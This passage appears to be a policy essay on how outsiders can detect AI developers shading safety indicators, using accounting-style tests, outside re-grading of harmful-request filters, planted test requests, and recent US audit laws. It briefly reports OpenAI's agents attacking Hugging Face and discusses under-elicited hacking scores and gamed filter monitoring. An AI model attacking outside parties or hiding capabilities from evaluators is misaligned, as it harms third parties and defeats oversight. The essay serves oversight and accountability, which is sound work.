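Counting declared crossings cannot settle the question, because capability keeps rising. Suppose a threshold lies at 100 on some scale of ability, and a developer's successive models score 80, 95, 110 and 125. After the second model, the developer softens the consequences of crossing the threshold, then declares that the third and fourth models have crossed it. The record is the same whether the developer is honest and would have declared both crossings under the old rules, or would have denied them.

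An outsider could learn more from two models of similar ability, one tested before the developer loosened its rules and one after. If the developer called a score of 95 safe under the strict rules but declared the threshold crossed as a precaution at 95 under the looser ones, the change in rules would be the likely reason. Two developers with equally capable models could allow a similar comparison if only one had loosened its rules. In practice, later models are nearly always more capable, and developers define their thresholds differently.

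## Features that make shading of a safety indicator detectable

Accounting researchers can test for earnings management because company accounts have features such as a fixed zero point and thousands of comparable reports. Most published AI safety results lack these features, but developers and lawmakers can still decide what future results will look like. The table lists nine features, each with a test that depends on it and an AI example.

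| Feature | Test that depends on it | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Comparing a reporter with its own past | One version of MASK for successive models |
| Many comparable reports | Looking for bunching at a limit | Weekly rate of harmful requests that a filter misses |
| Unrounded value with sample size | Separating a pass from a failure, and both from chance | "493 lies in 1,000 questions" instead of "0.49" |
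| Threshold set before measurement | Treating the threshold as a target | A release limit that the developer publishes before the first test |
| Predictors of the normal value | Estimating discretionary accruals | Predicting a hacking score from programming scores |
| Independent counterpart | Comparing earnings with cash flow | An outsider's run of the same test |
| Later outcomes | Checking whether accruals reverse | Successful attacks on a filter after release |
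| Log of all runs and restatements | Comparing original accounts with corrected ones | Every MASK run on a model, including the worst |
| Differences in incentive | Comparing capped with uncapped bonus plans | The same test on models for sale and models for research only |

### What goes wrong without each feature

If a developer changes an indicator's definition, outsiders can't compare its new results with its old ones, as happened when xAI changed MASK. But tests need updating. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends regularly updating even the rules for counting the money and computing power that go into a model. A developer can keep its results comparable by scoring one model under both the old and new versions of a test.

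Rounding can hide which side of a limit a result is on. Results of 0.496, 0.499 and 0.504 all become 0.50, although only 0.504 breaks a limit of 0.50. Readers also need the sample size to judge whether a close pass, such as Grok 4.1's 0.49, could be due to chance.

A developer that sets its limit after seeing the result does not need to shade the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, recommends that testers publicly register their thresholds, decision rules and permitted deviations before running a test. A registration date would have shown whether xAI chose its limit of 1 in 2 before it knew Grok 4's score.

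The same proposal asks testers to record the score they expect. This gives outsiders something like the Jones model's estimate of normal accruals. Suppose that among earlier models, hacking scores rose by 6 points for every 10 points on ordinary programming tests, with a typical error of 5 points. A new model gains 20 points in programming, so its hacking score should rise by about 12. If the developer reports no rise, outsiders have a reason to ask how hard the developer tried to elicit the model's hacking ability. But the developer may instead have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, which would produce the same result.

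In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Google replied that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that further evaluations had confirmed the update was safe. That may be true, but after such a jump in general ability, readers would need to see the new results.

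An independent second figure is most useful for checking a safety indicator when a developer can't improve one without worsening the other. Casper and colleagues propose separate legal thresholds for a model's cost and its computing power, because a developer can reduce one by increasing the other. Replacing expensive human-written training data with cheap machine-generated data lowers the cost but uses a lot more computing power, which moves the developer closer to the second threshold. The reverse switch saves computing power but raises the cost. A dishonesty rate has no second figure that works this way, so outsiders have to repeat the test to check it.

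Nobody can tell that an estimate was wrong without later outcomes to compare it with. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers share risk assessments from before and after release, and that only those who contribute should receive the others' information. If a developer predicts that attackers will get past a filter 1% of the time and they later succeed 5% of the time, comparing the two figures shows the error but not whether it was honest. A series of errors in the same direction would be stronger evidence of shading. If honest errors are equally likely in either direction, ten in a row in the developer's favor would happen about once in a thousand times.

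A reader also needs to know which results the developer left out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a study that collects eight outcome measures and reports only the two with significant effects. With eight unrelated measures and no real effects, there is a 34% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

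Cost figures also depend on what developers count. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the cost of training another model that was used to train V3. They want developers to itemise their costs and to count discarded versions of a model, which guidelines from the industry's Frontier Model Forum exclude.

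An odd pattern may have an innocent cause even when the record is complete, so researchers look for comparisons in which only the incentive differs. These comparisons need a lot of data, because detecting a difference in an effect between two groups takes roughly four times as many observations as detecting an effect as large as that difference in the combined data.

### How many reports a test for bunching needs

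In the earlier illustration of the bunching test, 3% of reports were in the interval just on the unfavourable side of a threshold, and the neighbouring intervals had 5% and 7%. With these shares, the test statistic depends only on the number of reports, N:

statistic = −0.03N / √(0.0555N) ≈ −0.127 × √N

For a limit on risk, the gap would be just above the limit instead of just below it, but the calculation is the same.

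| Reports | Expected statistic | A possible source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.6 | One developer's major models over five years |
| 52 | −0.9 | One filter's weekly rate for a year |
| 240 | −2.0 | Weekly rates from five developers for 11 months |
| 480 | −2.8 | Weekly rates from five developers for 22 months |
| 1,000 | −4.0 | Weekly rates from five developers for almost four years |

Reaching the usual standard of −1.96 takes about 240 reports. Even then, a researcher would detect the gap only about half the time, because the statistic varies from sample to sample. About 480 reports would raise that chance to 80%. With 20 honest reports, an average of 1.2 would fall in the interval, and 29% of the time none would, so an empty interval would be weak evidence of shading.

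Weekly monitoring rates could supply enough reports to detect shading, provided several developers use the same definition and limit. One filter's rates would not be independent, though, because a weakness that attackers find in March may still be there in April. A year of weekly rates from one filter would therefore contain less information than 52 independent rates.

Incident severity grades could also be numerous. Suppose a developer's staff grade 600 incidents a year from 1 to 5 and must tell a regulator about any incident graded 3 or higher. With only five possible grades, nobody can say how many 3s a smooth distribution would have. But outsiders could re-grade a random sample of the 2s and 3s without seeing the original grades. If they raised many 2s to 3 but lowered few 3s to 2, that would suggest the staff had graded incidents down to avoid reporting them.

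Legally defined incidents will be much rarer. An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, counted the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) as a critical safety incident only if the theft led to death or injury.

A single verdict per model, such as "below the threshold", doesn't give the distance from the threshold, so even a thousand such verdicts could not reveal bunching. Scores would be better, but a developer that releases four major models a year, with one score each, would need 60 years to publish 240 of them.

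### A worked example: harmful requests that a filter misses

Suppose a developer's safety case assumes that a filter stops at least 99% of harmful requests. The developer announces in advance that it will stop adding users if the filter misses more than 1% in any week, and will resume only after repairing the filter.

In a typical week's sample, the filter stops 4,950 harmful requests. A second, more sensitive filter picks out 200 suspicious requests that the main filter let through, and staff grade each as harmful or harmless. If they grade 50 as harmful, the main filter has missed 50 of 5,000, or exactly 1%. If they grade 53 as harmful, the rate is 1.06% and the developer has broken its limit. Staff can get back to 1% by regrading three borderline requests as harmless.

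The count also varies by chance. A filter with a true rate of 1% would exceed the limit in nearly half of all weeks, and one with a true rate of 0.8% in about one week in twenty. Because of this variation, as with the weather in the Chinese pollution data, a sharp drop in the number of weeks between counts of 50 and 51 would suggest that somebody acted after seeing the count. With only 52 weeks of data, the drop would be hard to establish.

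Outside re-grading can find the problem sooner. Each week, outsiders re-grade a random 100 of the requests that staff graded harmless, without knowing the reported rate. At the end of the year, a researcher compares the weeks when the rate was likely to be close to 1% with the other weeks:

| | Weeks near the limit | Other weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weeks | 12 | 40 |
| "Harmless" requests that outsiders re-graded | 1,200 | 4,000 |
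| Requests that outsiders called harmful | 60 | 120 |
| Share | 5% | 3% |

The overall share is 3.46%, so:

standard error = √(0.0346 × 0.9654 × (1/1,200 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 0.006

The difference of 2 percentage points is about 3.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also large enough to matter, because 2% of the roughly 150 requests staff grade harmless each week is three requests. The calculation treats requests as independent, so it somewhat overstates the certainty if requests from the same week resemble each other.

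The 3% in other weeks may only mean that the outsiders are stricter than the staff. An honest difference in standards should be about the same every week, so comparing weeks largely removes its effect.

The researcher has to sort the weeks by something the staff's grading can't affect, such as the number of suspicious requests. Otherwise a grading error could decide which group a week falls into, a problem similar to the one Healy had at the bonus floor. But weeks with many suspicious requests are also busy, and tired staff make more mistakes. To check for this, outsiders should also re-grade requests that staff called harmful. Tired staff would err in both directions, while staff who were shading would mostly err in one. Weeks far above the limit are useful too, because staff are even busier then, but a few generous grades can't bring the result under the limit.

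This design would still miss a change to the second filter. If the developer made it less sensitive, so that staff saw only 25 of the 50 missed requests, the reported rate would fall to about 0.5% even if staff graded every request correctly. Outsiders could catch this by sending their own harmful requests. If they sent 100 a week, a filter that really missed 1% would let through about 52 in a year, twice as many as the reported rate implies. That gap would be too large to be due to chance, provided that the outsiders' requests are about as hard to catch as real ones and the developer can't recognise them.

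Re-grading 5,200 requests at five minutes each would take only about 430 hours a year. Confidentiality is probably the harder problem, because the outsiders would be reading users' conversations, including dangerous ones.

### Sharp limits and judgement

The 1% limit gives staff a reason to regrade three borderline requests, but it also helps outsiders identify which weeks to examine. If the developer instead promised to keep the filter "adequately effective", staff would have no reason to care about the difference between 50 and 53. But managers could call the filter adequate at 1%, 2% or 3%, and no statistical test could show that they had stretched the term. Vague thresholds may therefore reduce shading near any particular number but increase the amount that goes undetected.

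A developer can reduce the temptation to shade the indicator without hiding the number by making the consequences gradual. For example, it might investigate at 0.8%, add human reviewers at 1% and shut off the riskiest features at 1.5%. The bonus plans Healy studied worked partly like this. Gradual consequences would also make shading harder to detect, because staff would have less to gain at each step, but an outsider should accept that if there is less shading.

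There is still a good case for judgement. The missed-request rate gives a vague question about poisons the same weight as a request for complete instructions, and a developer that focuses on this rate may neglect the rare request that could kill people. A fixed test can also become irrelevant when attackers change their methods. Gallagher cites Dean Ball's argument that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so the lack of detailed requirements in California's law may be a strength.

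Anthropic's Risk Reports are an attempt to exercise judgement well. Williams and Freund describe them as overall assessments that Anthropic will publish every three to six months, with its reasons for continuing development and deployment. They cover some models used only internally. An expert who disagrees with the reasoning can say where it fails, which they couldn't do with a bare score. But Anthropic still chooses the evidence, so readers can test the argument more easily than the facts behind it.

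Developers could also make their judgements easier to check by stating them as probabilities. Suppose a developer estimates that each of ten safeguards has a 10% chance of being defeated within a year, and attackers defeat three of them. If the estimates were sound and the cases unrelated, three or more failures would occur only about 7% of the time. The result would be some evidence of shading, though not proof, and readers could not make this calculation if the developer had only called each risk "low".

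Sharp limits suit indicators that recur every week and for which no single value matters much. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is a complicated question that rarely comes up, and a single numerical limit would probably give a false sense of precision. For such questions, I would prefer published reasoning with the underlying scores.

### Reporting standards and audit laws

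Existing standards and laws supply some of the nine features. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lets developers meet some of its criteria with general statements about a suite of tests. This saves repetition, but a true statement about the suite could hide that the developer put less effort into the one test that came close to a threshold.

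These are the main American laws on outside checks, with their status after the changes of 2026:

| Law | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish a framework, summaries of results and reasons for changes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Similar publication, plus a yearly independent audit |
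| California AB 1405 | Passed in 2026, with registration compulsory from January 2029 | AI auditors register with the state and follow independence rules |
| California SB 813 | Passed in 2026, with a deadline of January 2028 | The state selects verification organisations and consults on standards |

SB 53 lets the developer set the thresholds. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but the section doesn't require sample sizes, unrounded scores or a list of runs. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their removal among several changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

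SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that picked a strict grader because the score was too close to a threshold might fail the good-faith requirement. But the state would need evidence of why the developer chose the grader, and a log of all runs is the obvious place to find it.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, making Illinois the third state, after California and New York, with such requirements for large developers. The Illinois law goes further by providing for audits of compliance with its framework requirements. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes these audits as the first of their kind in the United States.

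Under the earlier text of the Illinois law, the auditor sees unredacted documents, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and machine-readable summaries of its test results. The machine-readable format would make it easier to assemble many reports, but they would still not be comparable because each developer chooses its own tests.

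An audit tells readers little if it checks a company against a weak standard. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. She says it is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding protections to its risk tiers. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, but readers would learn very little from that finding. In financial reporting, by contrast, an independent board writes the accounting standards, and a federal regulator supervises the board.

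SB 813 could become a first step towards such a board. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill requires working groups on standards and a process for designating independent organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. Using these organisations is voluntary for developers, according to an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. An early version would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. CalMatters' summary of the final bill doesn't mention that protection, so developers now have less reason to volunteer.

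Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not audit their own work and must disclose material gaps in the evidence they received. They must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, which would let a later investigator reconstruct an old verdict. However, the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not itself require anyone to publish it.

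BSA, a trade association of software companies, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 partly because AI auditing was immature. BSA has a point, and developing the field will also cost money. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR may well have been impartial, but an investigator that relies on the company it is investigating for that much computing power is less independent than it should be.

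### Whether the rules reach operating changes

After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, stricter accounting rules may have pushed some managers to manage earnings by changing operations, so rules for AI reports need to cover what developers do as well as the figures they publish. Financial auditors check the figures and rarely challenge business decisions. The AI laws are almost the reverse. AB 1405 defines a covered audit as one of internal controls, processes or systems, and the earlier Illinois text requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, but neither explicitly requires the auditor to repeat a safety test.

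An auditor could discover some operating changes that don't show up in the published figures. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will read 20% of the logs and they read only 10%, the auditor should report a deviation. Reading 10% may comply, however, if the developer promised only "appropriate monitoring". The developer can also change the 20% to 10% in the framework, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. Audits may therefore lead developers to write vaguer promises instead of breaking specific ones. Illinois could watch for this by comparing frameworks from before and after 2028.

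A developer can also avoid a bad figure by never running the test. Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include mandatory experiments and protection for people who report information about risks. An employee who proposed a test will know if it was never run, but an auditor who sees only completed tests may not. Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law already lets covered employees sue over retaliation.
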